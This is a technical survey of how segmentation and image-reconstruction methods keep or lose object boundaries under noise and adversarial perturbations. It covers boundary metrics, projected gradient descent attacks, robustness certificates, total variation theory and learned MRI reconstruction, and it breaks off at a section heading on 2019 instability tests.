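# Do learned perception systems keep object boundaries intact under noisy or adversarial input?

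## How boundary survival is defined and measured

Machine perception software works out from sensor data what is in a scene and where. The sensor may be a camera, a medical scanner or a LiDAR unit, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Users often need the outlines of objects as well as a list of them. Driving software has to locate the edge between road and kerb, and a doctor planning treatment needs the outline of the tumour. Most current systems get these outlines from neural networks trained on hand-labelled images. In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. The pixels assigned to one object or class form a mask, and the predicted boundary is the line between adjacent masks.

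These outlines have faults even on clean images. In *Learning from Adversity*, Kim and Hwang (2026) present a tool for repairing masks and observe that leading segmentation models still draw imprecise contours around complicated shapes and confuse similar objects. Sensor noise, fog and deliberate tampering add errors. Boundary survival is therefore a matter of how much worse an already imperfect outline becomes. The answer depends heavily on the type of disturbance allowed and the scoring method.

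### Edges and object boundaries

An edge is a place where brightness, colour or depth changes sharply. Martin, Fowlkes and Malik (2004), in *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries*, define an object boundary as a contour where pixels stop belonging to one object or surface and start belonging to another. *Traditional methods in Edge, Corner and Boundary detection* (2022) lists four causes of edges: changes in surface direction, depth, surface colour and illumination. Changes in illumination produce edges where there is no object boundary. For example, a tree's shadow across a road can be the sharpest line in the picture, with road on both sides of it. An object boundary can also have hardly any edge, as when a grey coat is seen against a grey wall.

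Classical edge detectors show both mismatches. The Canny detector, which looks for steps in brightness, marks edges throughout textured surfaces where there is no boundary, as Martin and colleagues point out, and misses the boundary between two textures of similar average brightness. They trained a classifier on brightness, colour and texture together, using 12,000 segmentations drawn by people, and it clearly outperformed the older detectors. The reference outline is itself partly a matter of judgement, because their human subjects did not fully agree with one another. The median person scored 0.80 against the others on the F-measure, which combines the share of marked pixels that are right (precision) with the share of true boundary pixels found (recall), and on which 1 is perfect agreement.

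A method that "preserves edges" in an image does not necessarily preserve object boundaries in a model's output. Total variation denoising, for instance, protects edges by smoothing an image while permitting sharp jumps, but a segmentation model can still lose a pedestrian's outline when it processes the cleaned image.

A boundary can fail in four ways:

- It vanishes, as when the mask of a pedestrian dissolves into the road behind.
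- It shifts, so that the pedestrian is there but too thin, too fat or displaced.
- It appears where there is none, as when a model turns a shadow into a kerb.
- It keeps its place while the label on one side becomes wrong. The outline of the pedestrian is intact, but the region inside it now counts as road.

Scores differ in which failures they detect. For example, if a model exactly swaps the object and background labels, a score that compares only contours stays close to perfect even though every pixel is mislabeled.

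The relative effect of these failures varies with the system. *SPiXSeg* (2026) measures them on clean images for a model that finds the object a phrase describes by choosing among superpixels, small patches of neighbouring pixels. The patches follow object outlines only roughly, so even a perfect choice of patches would score 88.9 out of 100 on overlap with the true mask. The model loses another 7.0 points. Failing to find the target, or selecting a different object, costs 3.9 of these, and masks that find the target but leave out some of its patches or include too many cost 2.2. The coarse outlines therefore account for a larger loss, 11.1 points, than picking the wrong object or missing it.

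### Corruptions, perturbations and budgets

The research studies two kinds of disturbance, corruptions and adversarial perturbations, and results for one do not carry over to the other. A corruption is a degradation that no adversary chose. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) used 19 types, grouped into blur, noise, weather, digital effects such as JPEG compression, and geometric lens distortion. Most had five levels of severity. One type imitated the noise of real cameras, which is stronger in dark pixels than in bright ones.

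An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes for the particular model and image so as to cause the largest error, or a chosen error, within a size limit. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) puts the contrast in terms of averages. Corruption robustness is the expected share of correct answers over a distribution $C$ of corruptions,

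$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x))=y)\,\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. Adversarial robustness replaces that average over disturbances with the worst case.

A toy calculation illustrates the gap between random noise and a deliberate attack. Take a detector that adds up a million pixel values with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If noise pushes each pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the pushes cancel, and the total moves by about $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$ times the weight, since 1,000 is the square root of a million. An attacker who matches the sign of each push to the sign of its weight moves the total by $1{,}000{,}000\,\varepsilon$ times the weight, a thousand times as far, while changing each pixel by the same amount. Neural networks are more complicated than this, but *Are Adversarial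 Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Still, Kamann and Rother cite work by Ford and colleagues in which training procedures that improved adversarial robustness also helped against many corruptions.

The limit on a perturbation's size is called the budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, and it must be stated with the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with brightness running from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 lets an opponent change every pixel by up to 0.01. Changing every pixel by the full 0.01 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 10. But an $\ell_2$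 budget of 10 also lets an opponent flip 100 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, which is enough to draw or erase a line 100 pixels long.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the brightness step between two neighbouring pixels can shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, because each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$. A strong edge therefore remains in the input after a small $\ell_\infty$ attack, so if the predicted boundary disappears, the failure is in the model.

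### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for a damaging perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, both for testing models and for adversarial training, in which a model learns from images perturbed against it. Each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

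Here $x$ is the clean image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct labelling and $\theta$ the network's weights, which stay fixed. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives for every pixel value the direction of change that would increase the loss, and how steeply.
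2. Keep only the sign, plus or minus. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit all pixels may move equally far, so the steepness does not matter.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set $x+S$ (the operation $\Pi$). For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In practice one also keeps it within the valid range of brightness.

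Repeat until the loss stops rising. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, which may not be the highest one, so testers restart it from random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five small images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs with one label per image. Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, and the usual loss is an average over all of them. An attacker can raise that average more by relabelling a wide stretch of road than by moving a kerb three pixels. A model's score under ordinary PGD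 is therefore poor evidence of how well its boundaries would survive an attack aimed at them.

### Attacks bound robustness from above, certificates from below

When a model keeps 70 of 100 pixels correct under an attack, its true worst case within that attack's budget is 70 or lower, because a better attack might exist. Measured robustness is therefore an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The 46% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for their hardened network on thumbnail photographs, under the strongest attacks in their tests, is also an upper bound.

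A certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a given output. If a proof covers 50 of the 100 pixels, and those 50 are correct, then

$$\text{certified }(50)\;\le\;\text{true worst case}\;\le\;\text{measured under attack }(70).$$

Better attacks push the right-hand figure down and better proofs push the left-hand one up. The distance between them is what nobody knows.

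Measured and certified robustness figures can both mislead. A defence can spoil the attacker's gradient without making the model more stable, in which case PGD stalls and the measured score is misleadingly high. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes as one built with knowledge of the defence in order to get round it. A certificate holds only for one norm and one budget, so a proof about small $\ell_2$ changes does not cover fog. Some proofs hold only with high probability, including those from randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. A proof that an output cannot change also does not show that the output is correct, so a boundary in the wrong place can be certified to stay there. To certify that a contour is fixed, the pixels on both sides of it need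 certificates. If a strip along the contour has none, the boundary may move anywhere inside that strip, however much of the image the proof covers.

### Scoring a boundary

The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the predicted and the true mask share, divided by the number that lie in at least one of them. In terms of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

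$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

The mean IoU over classes is called mIoU. *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) notes that a main drawback of IoU is that it does not measure boundary accuracy. Kamann and Rother's measure of damage has the same drawback because it is based on mIoU: it takes $1-\mathrm{mIoU}$ relative to the same quantity for a reference model.

Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, trace it to simple geometry. As an object grows, the number of pixels inside it grows with the square of its width, and the number along its contour only in proportion to the width. Their remedy is to compute the same ratio on a band. Let $B_{\text{true}}$ be the pixels of the true mask that lie within distance $d$ of its own contour, and $B_{\text{pred}}$ the same band of the predicted mask. Then

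$$\text{Boundary IoU}=\frac{|B_{\text{true}}\cap B_{\text{pred}}|}{|B_{\text{true}}\cup B_{\text{pred}}|}.$$

If a prediction loses 3 pixels on every side of a 100 by 100 pixel square, the predicted mask measures 94 by 94 and IoU is 8,836/10,000, or 0.88. With a 3-pixel band, Boundary IoU is 0, because the true mask's band consists of the three outermost layers, which the prediction lacks, so the two bands share no pixels. The same error gives an IoU of 0.97 on a 400 by 400 square and 0.40 on an upright rectangle of 30 by 12 pixels, roughly the size of a distant pedestrian.

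| True object (pixels) | IoU after losing 3 pixels per side | Boundary IoU, band of 3 | Boundary IoU, band of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 × 400 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 30 × 12 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

The two squares have the same Boundary IoU because a uniform inward shift of $s$ pixels gives $(d-s)/(d+s)$, which does not depend on the size of the square as long as the band leaves some interior. On the small rectangle, a 15-pixel band covers the whole object, so Boundary IoU equals mask IoU. These figures use the convention in published code such as awi-response's *boundary_helpers*, which takes the outer $d$ layers of pixels in the mask as the band. Taken literally, the definition by Cheng and colleagues makes the band one pixel wider, which raises the squares' scores of zero to 0.14.

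A larger $d$ tolerates more disagreement between boundaries. Cheng and colleagues recommend setting it to 2% of the image diagonal, which averaged about 15 pixels in the datasets they examined. For Cityscapes, a set of high-resolution street scenes, they recommend the same distance in pixels. At that width, two experts independently outlining the same object had a median Boundary IoU above 0.9, which by the formula above corresponds to a uniform shift of less than one pixel. A 3-pixel shift is therefore larger than the typical difference between careful annotators, though an older study cited by Cheng and colleagues found disagreements of up to about 1% of the diagonal, which would be 7 or 8 pixels.

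The F-measure on contours is less gradual. The eroded square scores close to 1 at a tolerance of 3 pixels and 0 at a tolerance of 2. Boundary IoU, however, ignores holes deep inside a mask, so a disc and a ring with the same outer rim can score 1. Cheng and colleagues suggest reporting the lower of IoU and Boundary IoU, and found that Boundary IoU was no higher than IoU in 99.9% of cases.

Scores based on ordinary IoU can stay high even when object outlines are blurred. Cheng and colleagues shrank true masks to a grid of 28 by 28 cells and enlarged them again, which blurs the outline of every large object and changes nothing else. They then measured average precision, which summarizes how many objects a system finds with sufficient overlap. For large objects it was still 95 out of 100 with IoU, but 73 with the boundary version. On Cityscapes, the two scores were 91 and 56. The gap was wider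 for the outputs of a real model, Mask R-CNN, which scored 66 with IoU and 26 with the boundary version on large objects, even with the correct bounding boxes supplied. Eroding or blurring a mask only crudely imitates the errors networks make. Kim and Hwang found that such synthetic errors bear almost no relation to the edges and textures in the image, whereas they describe the mistakes of real models as structured and dependent on context. The resized masks therefore show how the scores behave but do not predict how a model will fail.

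Averaging over a whole scene hides even more. A person 400 pixels tall and 160 wide covers as many pixels as 178 people of 30 by 12, so the IoU of the class "person" may barely change if the model misses every distant pedestrian. Semantic segmentation also records no boundary between two people of the same class who overlap in the image, so no score computed from its labels can measure whether that boundary is lost.

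### When three pixels matter

*Too Far to See?* (2017) reports that in a widely used set of street images from Caltech, a pedestrian at least 80 pixels tall is typically within 20 metres of the camera, and one 30 pixels tall or less is beyond 60 metres. *Descriptor* (2026), which documents a thermal-camera dataset for driving, reports that more than 35% of the annotated people in the datasets it compares are at most 29 pixels tall. Citing the US road-safety regulator, it adds that a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian at least 50 metres away to have room to brake.

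At that size, a 3-pixel error in the mask can also distort distance estimates. The driver-assistance system in *Design of Sensor Fusion Driver Assistance System for Active Pedestrian Safety* (2022) estimates distance from the lowest pixel of the detected object, using a fitted curve. On a flat road, the geometry behind such a curve makes distance inversely proportional to how far the feet appear below the horizon. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 30 pixels high at 60 metres, the feet are about 26 pixels below the horizon. Trimming 3 pixels from the bottom of the mask raises the estimate to about 68 metres, which is dangerous because the pedestrian is closer than the system estimates. For a pedestrian 80 pixels tall at 20 metres, the same 3 pixels add less than a metre.

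Other tasks tolerate much larger errors. *InterLoc* (2025) locates road intersections from LiDAR points that a segmentation model has labelled as road. Its tests added segmentation errors to hand-made labels, up to a maximum setting of 20%. The median error in the position of the intersection's centre grew by less than 1 metre, and the 95th percentile by less than 2.5 metres. The method infers a single location from a large patch of road, so a ragged kerb line presumably does little harm, whereas a car steering along that kerb needs a more accurate line.

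## What total variation and sparse recovery guarantee about edges

Before neural networks became the usual method, engineers often cleaned a noisy image by solving an optimisation problem to find an image that stays close to the data and scores low on some measure of roughness. Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi proposed the best-known version in 1992. Chambolle and Łasica (2024), in *Inclusion and estimates for the jumps of minimizers in variational denoising*, call it largely outdated as a denoiser next to methods that use neural networks or libraries of image patches. But mathematicians have proved theorems about the edges in its output, which is rare for a machine perception method. These theorems concern jumps in brightness, not objects or labels.

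### The Rudin-Osher-Fatemi problem

Write $f$ for the noisy image and $u$ for a candidate clean one. The Rudin-Osher-Fatemi problem, or ROF, is

$$\min_u\;\mathrm{TV}(u)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\|u-f\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the total variation (TV), the summed size of all brightness changes across the image, and the second is the squared distance to the data. TV adds up the steepness of the slopes where $u$ is smooth, and where $u$ jumps along a line, it adds the height of the jump times the length of the line. A larger $\lambda$ means stronger smoothing. Exactly one image attains the minimum.

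The TV penalty preserves sharp edges because it is no larger for a sharp edge than for a gradual one of the same height. A row of pixels that climbs from black (0) to white (1) has a TV of 1 whether it climbs in a single step or in ten steps of 0.1. An older type of penalty adds up the squared differences, which gives 1 for the single step but only 0.1 for the ten small ones, so minimising it turns sharp steps into ramps, which look like blurred edges. In the continuous version, a ramp of height $h$ and width $w$ has a squared penalty of $h^2/w$. This grows without limit as the ramp gets steeper, so the solution cannot contain a true jump. Lauze's short course *Total variation in Image Analysis* introduces TV as the natural response to this failure of quadratic penalties.

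TV also separates edges from noise better than the sum of squared differences does. A row of 100 pixels that alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 has a TV of 9.9, about ten times that of the black-to-white edge. The sum of squared differences is about 1 for both.

### Jump inclusion

In 2007, Vicent Caselles, Antonin Chambolle and Matteo Novaga proved that ROF creates no new edges. Let $J_f$ be the set of points where the data jump and $J_u$ the set where the solution jumps. Then

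$$J_u\subseteq J_f ,$$

apart from a set of zero length, and at each remaining edge the jump in the solution is no higher than the jump in the data.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the solution jumped from 0.4 to 0.6 at a point where the data pass smoothly through 0.5. Inserting a narrow plateau at 0.5 between the two levels leaves TV unchanged, because the total rise is still 0.2, but reduces the distance to the data there from 0.1 to nearly zero. The altered signal has a lower objective value, so the original cannot have been the minimiser. If the data have some other value at that point, moving the jump sideways or changing the height of the plateau leads to the same contradiction. But if the data also jump from 0.4 to 0.6 there, a plateau only worsens the fit, so the solution can keep the edge.

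In two dimensions, sliding a piece of an edge also changes its length a little. Chambolle and Łasica use a similar mixture of the solution and a shifted copy, and show that the argument works whenever the penalty changes smoothly under such shifts. Their theorem covers colour images and many other convex penalties. It does not cover a version of colour total variation built on the spectral norm, and when they tried that version on a noisy colour photograph, the edges came out jagged.

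The guarantee can also fail when the smoothing is adapted to the image. Engineers may want to smooth flat areas strongly and textured ones lightly, so they let the weight on TV vary from place to place. Jalalzai (2012), in *Discontinuities of the minimizers of the weighted or anisotropic total variation*, proved that such a weight can create edges that are not in the data. Hintermüller, Papafitsoros and Rautenberg (2016), in *Analytical aspects of spatially adapted total variation regularisation*, showed that in one dimension a new edge can appear only where the slope of the weight abruptly increases. They also found that varying the weight on the distance term instead, with ordinary TV, creates no new edges.

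### Which real edges disappear

Jump inclusion guarantees that every edge in the solution was in the data, but the solution may lack edges that the data had. A uniformly grey image has no edges, so it satisfies the theorem, and ROF returns such an image once $\lambda$ is large enough. Cristoferi, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) proved in *Monotonicity of the jump set and jump amplitudes in one-dimensional TV denoising* that, as $\lambda$ grows, the jumps in a denoised one-dimensional signal shrink or disappear and never come back.

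Their proof uses an equivalent problem called the taut string. A string is pulled tight from end to end through a corridor that extends $\lambda$ above and below a plot of the data's running total. The slope of the string at each point is the denoised signal, so the signal jumps where the string has a corner. A tight string has corners only where it bends around a corner of the corridor wall, and the wall has corners only where the data jump. As the corridor widens, the string bends around fewer of these corners, until it runs straight. For two-dimensional images, Jalalzai discusses the same orderly disappearance of jumps as an open problem, settled only for images with circular symmetry.

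A bright disc shows how much contrast the method removes even from a perfectly clean image. Let the data have height $h$ inside a circle of radius $r$ and 0 outside. The solution is a disc with the same outline and a lower height $c$. Its TV is $2\pi r c$, the height times the circumference, so ROF minimises

$$2\pi r\,c+\frac{\pi r^2\,(h-c)^2}{2\lambda}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

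$$h-c=\frac{2\lambda}{r},$$

and if $2\lambda/r$ is at least $h$, the disc disappears. With $h=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.6$, where lengths are in pixels and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Radius of disc | Contrast lost | Contrast kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | all (the formula gives 0.40) | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The largest disc keeps its outline exactly in place and most of its contrast. The smallest disappears, even though the image has no noise. A value of 0.6 is heavy smoothing on this scale. At 0.06, the disc of radius 3 would also keep 0.26, but much more noise would remain in a noisy image.

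The factor $2/r$ is the disc's perimeter divided by its area. Every shape that ROF lowers without deforming loses $\lambda$ times this ratio. *Geometric properties of solutions to the total variation denoising problem* (Chambolle, Duval and colleagues, 2016) shows that a connected shape avoids deformation exactly when it is convex and has a smooth outline whose curvature never exceeds the shape's perimeter divided by its area.

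Thin objects have a high ratio, so they are among the first to vanish as $\lambda$ grows. A long strip of width $w$ loses about $2\lambda/w$ of its contrast value, so with the numbers above a pole 4 pixels wide vanishes however tall it is. A distant pedestrian of 30 by 12 pixels has a perimeter of 84 and an area of 360, and would lose roughly 0.14. That is nearly half of a contrast of 0.3, and enough to erase a grey coat that differs from the wall behind it by 0.1.

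For the pedestrian the rule is only approximate, because a rectangle has sharp corners and ROF rounds them. Jalalzai describes the solution one brightness level at a time: the region where $u$ exceeds a level $t$ is the region $E$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Per}(E)+\int_E (t-f)\,dx ,$$

where $\mathrm{Per}(E)$ is its perimeter. Cutting a corner saves perimeter at the price of a little area. Working this out for a bright rectangle, the region above level $t$ ends at each corner in an arc of radius $\lambda/(h-t)$, which is at least 2 pixels in this example. Each level has its own arc, so the brightness slopes away across the corner. There is no jump along a new, rounder line, just as the inclusion theorem requires.

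Total variation smoothing removes features according to their size, shape and contrast. Strong, Aujol and Chan use this property in *Scale recognition, regularization parameter selection, and Meyer's G norm* to find the smallest $\lambda$ that removes every feature below a chosen threshold. The method is useful when everything below the threshold is unwanted. In a street scene, however, a patch of noise and a distant pedestrian can have the same size, shape and contrast, and then no value of $\lambda$ removes one and keeps the other.

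### Edges that come from the noise

The set $J_f$ in the inclusion theorem contains every jump in the observed data, including those caused by noise. In a noisy photograph, nearly every pixel differs from its neighbours, so nearly every border between two pixels counts as a jump and the theorem excludes almost nothing. Chambolle and colleagues consider the theorem of little interest for noisy images, which are the ones people use the method on.

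Chambolle and Łasica extend the theorem to data with bounded but wildly oscillating noise. They count a point as a possible edge if the average values of the data on the two sides of some line through it differ, however small the area around the point. All edges of the solution lie among these points. The result still concerns the noisy data, so it doesn't identify which edges were in the scene.

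Noise produces visible staircasing. Where the true brightness changes gently, as across a curved car door, the solution tends to consist of flat patches with small steps between them. These steps are false edges, and an edge detector run on the cleaned image may well mark them. Chambolle and colleagues attribute them to the noise, which adds jumps to the data that ROF can then preserve. *Recent Developments in Total Variation Image Restoration* (Chan, Esedoglu and colleagues, 2004) surveys modified versions of the method designed to reduce staircasing or to preserve contrast and texture better.

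Chambolle and colleagues proved a result for very weak noise that locates edges relative to the clean image. As both $\lambda$ and $\|w\|_2/\lambda$ shrink towards zero, where $w$ is the noise, the solution becomes exactly constant outside a narrow tube, which closes in on a region they call the extended support. For a disc, this region is the true edge, so any false steps lie close to the outline. For more complicated shapes, the region can be larger than the edge, and false steps may persist in the part beyond the edge.

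Ordinary noise is far from this limit. In a million-pixel image with a typical noise of 0.05 per pixel, $\|w\|_2$ is 50. At $\lambda=0.6$, the ratio $\|w\|_2/\lambda$ is 83, but it should be close to zero.

### How far a change in the data can move the solution

Attacks raise a different concern, namely how much the solution changes when somebody alters the data. For two inputs $f$ and $g$ with solutions $u_f$ and $u_g$,

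$$\|u_f-u_g\|_2\le\|f-g\|_2 .$$

Mathematicians call such a map non-expansive. Its Lipschitz constant, the upper limit on the change in output per unit of change in input, is 1. The inequality is a standard property of proximal mappings, the class of operations to which Jalalzai assigns ROF, and it follows from convexity. At the minimum, $(f-u_f)/\lambda$ is a generalised slope of TV at $u_f$, and likewise for $g$. Slopes of a convex function never decrease along the direction of travel, so

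$$\big\langle (f-u_f)-(g-u_g),\;u_f-u_g\big\rangle\ge 0 .$$

Rearranging gives $\|u_f-u_g\|_2^2\le\langle f-g,\,u_f-u_g\rangle$. The right-hand side is at most $\|f-g\|_2\,\|u_f-u_g\|_2$, and dividing by $\|u_f-u_g\|_2$ completes the proof.

A small perturbation therefore cannot grow as it passes through the denoiser. An ordinary neural network has no such limit. But the inequality sums squared errors over the whole image, so a serious local error may add little to the total. Deleting a 30-by-12-pixel pedestrian with contrast 0.3 changes an image by $0.3\times\sqrt{360}$, or 5.7, in the $\ell_2$ norm. Moving a 100-pixel stretch of kerb with the same contrast by 3 pixels changes it by 5.2. The inequality does not rule out an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 10 erasing three such pedestrians. Statistical results on TV have the same limitation. Chambolle and colleagues point out that the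 known optimality of one-dimensional TV denoising refers to $\ell_2$ error, which gives no geometric information about where the jumps are.

Jalalzai's level-by-level description gives a stronger guarantee for small $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Making the data brighter never shrinks the region where the solution is above a given level, and adding $\varepsilon$ to every pixel adds $\varepsilon$ to the whole solution. So if two inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every pixel, their solutions do too. Under an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, the disc that came out with a contrast of 0.26 still has a contrast of at least 0.24, and its edge stays in the same place. In the continuous problem, this effectively certifies the position of a strong edge.

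Random noise can be harder to bound this way than a deliberate attack. Among a million Gaussian noise values with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest is usually around 0.24, and if both sides of an edge could shift that far toward each other, a step of 0.26 might vanish. The certificate also covers only the cleaned image. Some defences against attack pass that image to a network, and the certificate does not cover the network's output.

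### Recovering an image from few measurements

Newer methods denoise better than TV, but Chambolle and Łasica still find it useful for large inverse problems, which involve reconstructing an image from indirect measurements. An MRI scanner, for example, measures spatial frequencies, and a shorter scan measures fewer of them. TV is a common classical baseline for the neural networks that now reconstruct images from such scans. Compressed sensing is the theory of when a small number of measurements is enough to recover the image.

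The measurement model is

$$y=Ax+e,\qquad \|e\|_2\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $x$ is the unknown image, $A$ a known matrix with fewer rows than the image has pixels, $y$ the recorded data and $e$ the measurement error. Infinitely many images fit the data, because adding any $z$ with $Az=0$ leaves the measurements unchanged. These invisible changes form the kernel of the measurement. To choose among the candidates, sparse reconstruction assumes that the signal, or its gradient, has few non-zero entries. A cartoon made of flat regions fits this assumption well, since its gradient is zero except along the outlines. The method then picks the image with the smallest TV among all those that agree with the data to within $\varepsilon$.

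Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao (2006), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, proved an error bound for signals that are themselves sparse, using the sum of absolute values in place of TV. Deanna Needell and Rachel Ward (2013), in *Stable Image Reconstruction Using Total Variation Minimization*, proved a counterpart for images with sparse gradients. Both results have the form

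$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\le C_1\,\varepsilon+C_2\,\frac{\sigma_s(x)}{\sqrt{s}} .$$

Here $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $s$ is the number of large entries that the measurements can support. The term $\sigma_s(x)$ is the sum of the magnitudes of all but the $s$ largest entries, taken over the signal in one theorem and over its gradient in the other. Needell and Ward's bound has an extra logarithmic factor, which disappears with slightly more measurements.

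If the gradient has at most $s$ non-zero entries and the measurements contain no error, the right-hand side is zero and the reconstruction is exact. Every edge keeps its position and full height, without the contrast loss that denoising causes. With errors, the bound holds for every $e$ of size up to $\varepsilon$, so it covers deliberate tampering as well as noise.

Like non-expansiveness, the bound limits the total error but not where it falls. Needell and Ward also bound the $\ell_2$ error of the gradient, which is more informative about edges. Erasing an edge of height 0.3 and length 100 pixels makes that error at least $0.3\times\sqrt{100}=3$. If the bound is below 3, the edge cannot vanish entirely or move as a whole, since a displaced edge is wrong in both its old and its new position. The edge may still fade or break up.

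### Conditions on the measurements and the scene

The theorems depend on a condition called the restricted isometry property. For every vector $v$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries, $A$ must nearly preserve its length:

$$(1-\delta_k)\,\|v\|_2^2\le\|Av\|_2^2\le(1+\delta_k)\,\|v\|_2^2 .$$

Candès, Romberg and Tao require $\delta_{3s}+3\delta_{4s}<2$, partly to ensure that no two different signals with $s$ non-zero entries each produce the same data. The difference between two such signals has at most $2s$ non-zero entries, and if $A$ nearly preserves its length, the difference cannot lie in the kernel of $A$. For images with sparse gradients, Needell and Ward impose the condition on wavelet coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of blocky patterns of different sizes.

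Enough suitable random measurements will satisfy the condition with high probability. Chambolle and colleagues summarise that TV needs a number of random samples nearly proportional to the number of edge pixels. Needell and Ward's theorem requires a constant times $s\log N$ measurements for an $N$ by $N$ image with $s$ edge pixels. For a 1,000 by 1,000 image with 10,000 edge pixels, $s\log N$ is about 69,000, compared with a million pixels in total, though the constant may be large. Checking whether a particular matrix satisfies the condition is computationally intractable in general, so a scanner's owner usually cannot confirm that the theorem applies to that scanner.

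Scenes are also less sparse than cartoons. Suppose the same image has a faint texture, with a gradient of 0.01 at each of the 990,000 pixels outside its 10,000 outline pixels. Then $\sigma_s(x)$ is 9,900, and dividing by $\sqrt{s}=100$ gives 99. An $\ell_2$ error of 99 spread evenly over a million pixels is about 0.1 per pixel, before multiplication by $C_2$. If $C_2$ is 10, the permitted error is about 1 per pixel, which is the whole range from black to white. The actual reconstruction may be much better than that, but the theorem's bound is too loose to guarantee its edges.

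When the measurements violate the condition, TV minimisation can reconstruct even a perfectly sparse scene incorrectly. For example, a scanner that records every second frequency along the vertical axis determines only the sum of each pixel and the pixel half a picture below it. A bright disc in the upper half, the same disc half a picture lower, and a disc of half the brightness in each position produce identical data. They also have identical TV, because halving a disc's brightness halves its TV. Minimising TV therefore cannot distinguish the true image from the others, and a lesion could appear in the wrong half of the scan with a perfectly sharp outline.

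## Learned reconstruction of MRI scans

An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, which are stored in a table called k-space. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail, including the sharpness of outlines. Operators can shorten a scan by measuring only part of k-space and using software to fill in the rest. Sparse reconstruction does this by relying on the image having few edges. Neural networks use patterns from earlier scans instead, which usually gives better pictures, but an outline in the picture may then come from those scans and not from the patient.

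### From frequencies to an image

Modern scanners use several receiving coils, each most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it. For coil $i$, the data are

$$y_i=MFS_i\,x+e_i ,$$

where $x$ is the image, $S_i$ multiplies each pixel by the coil's sensitivity there, $F$ is the Fourier transform, $M$ is the mask that keeps the recorded frequencies and drops the others, and $e_i$ is noise. Stacking the coils gives $y=Ax+e$, the same model as in compressed sensing.

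Most of the experiments below use fastMRI, a public collection of knee and brain scans with complete frequency tables. Researchers delete part of each table, reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare it with the image from the full data. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) uses fourfold acceleration, which keeps about a quarter of the data, while clinics often use only twofold.

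The simplest learned method fills the gaps in the measurements with zeros and inverts the Fourier transform, which gives a blurred image overlaid with displaced copies of the anatomy (aliasing). The method then cleans this image with a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages to capture its layout and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Engineers typically train the U-Net to minimize the average squared difference between its output and the reference images, which gives boundaries no special weight. If the measurements fit two positions of a boundary equally well, the output with the smallest expected error blurs the boundary into a strip of intermediate brightness between them.

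The end-to-end variational network, or VarNet, goes back to the measurements repeatedly. Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, reported the best results to that date on fastMRI for both knees and brains. In simplified form, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=x^t-\eta_t\,A^*(Ax^t-y)-N_t(x^t).$$

The middle term changes the current image to reduce the difference between the measurements it would produce and the real ones. Here $A^*$ converts measurements back into an image, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The last term is a correction computed by a small U-Net. *Attention Hybrid Variational Net for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2023) traces the scheme back to classical optimisation, which uses the gradient of the roughness penalty where VarNet uses its network.

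### The instability tests of 2019

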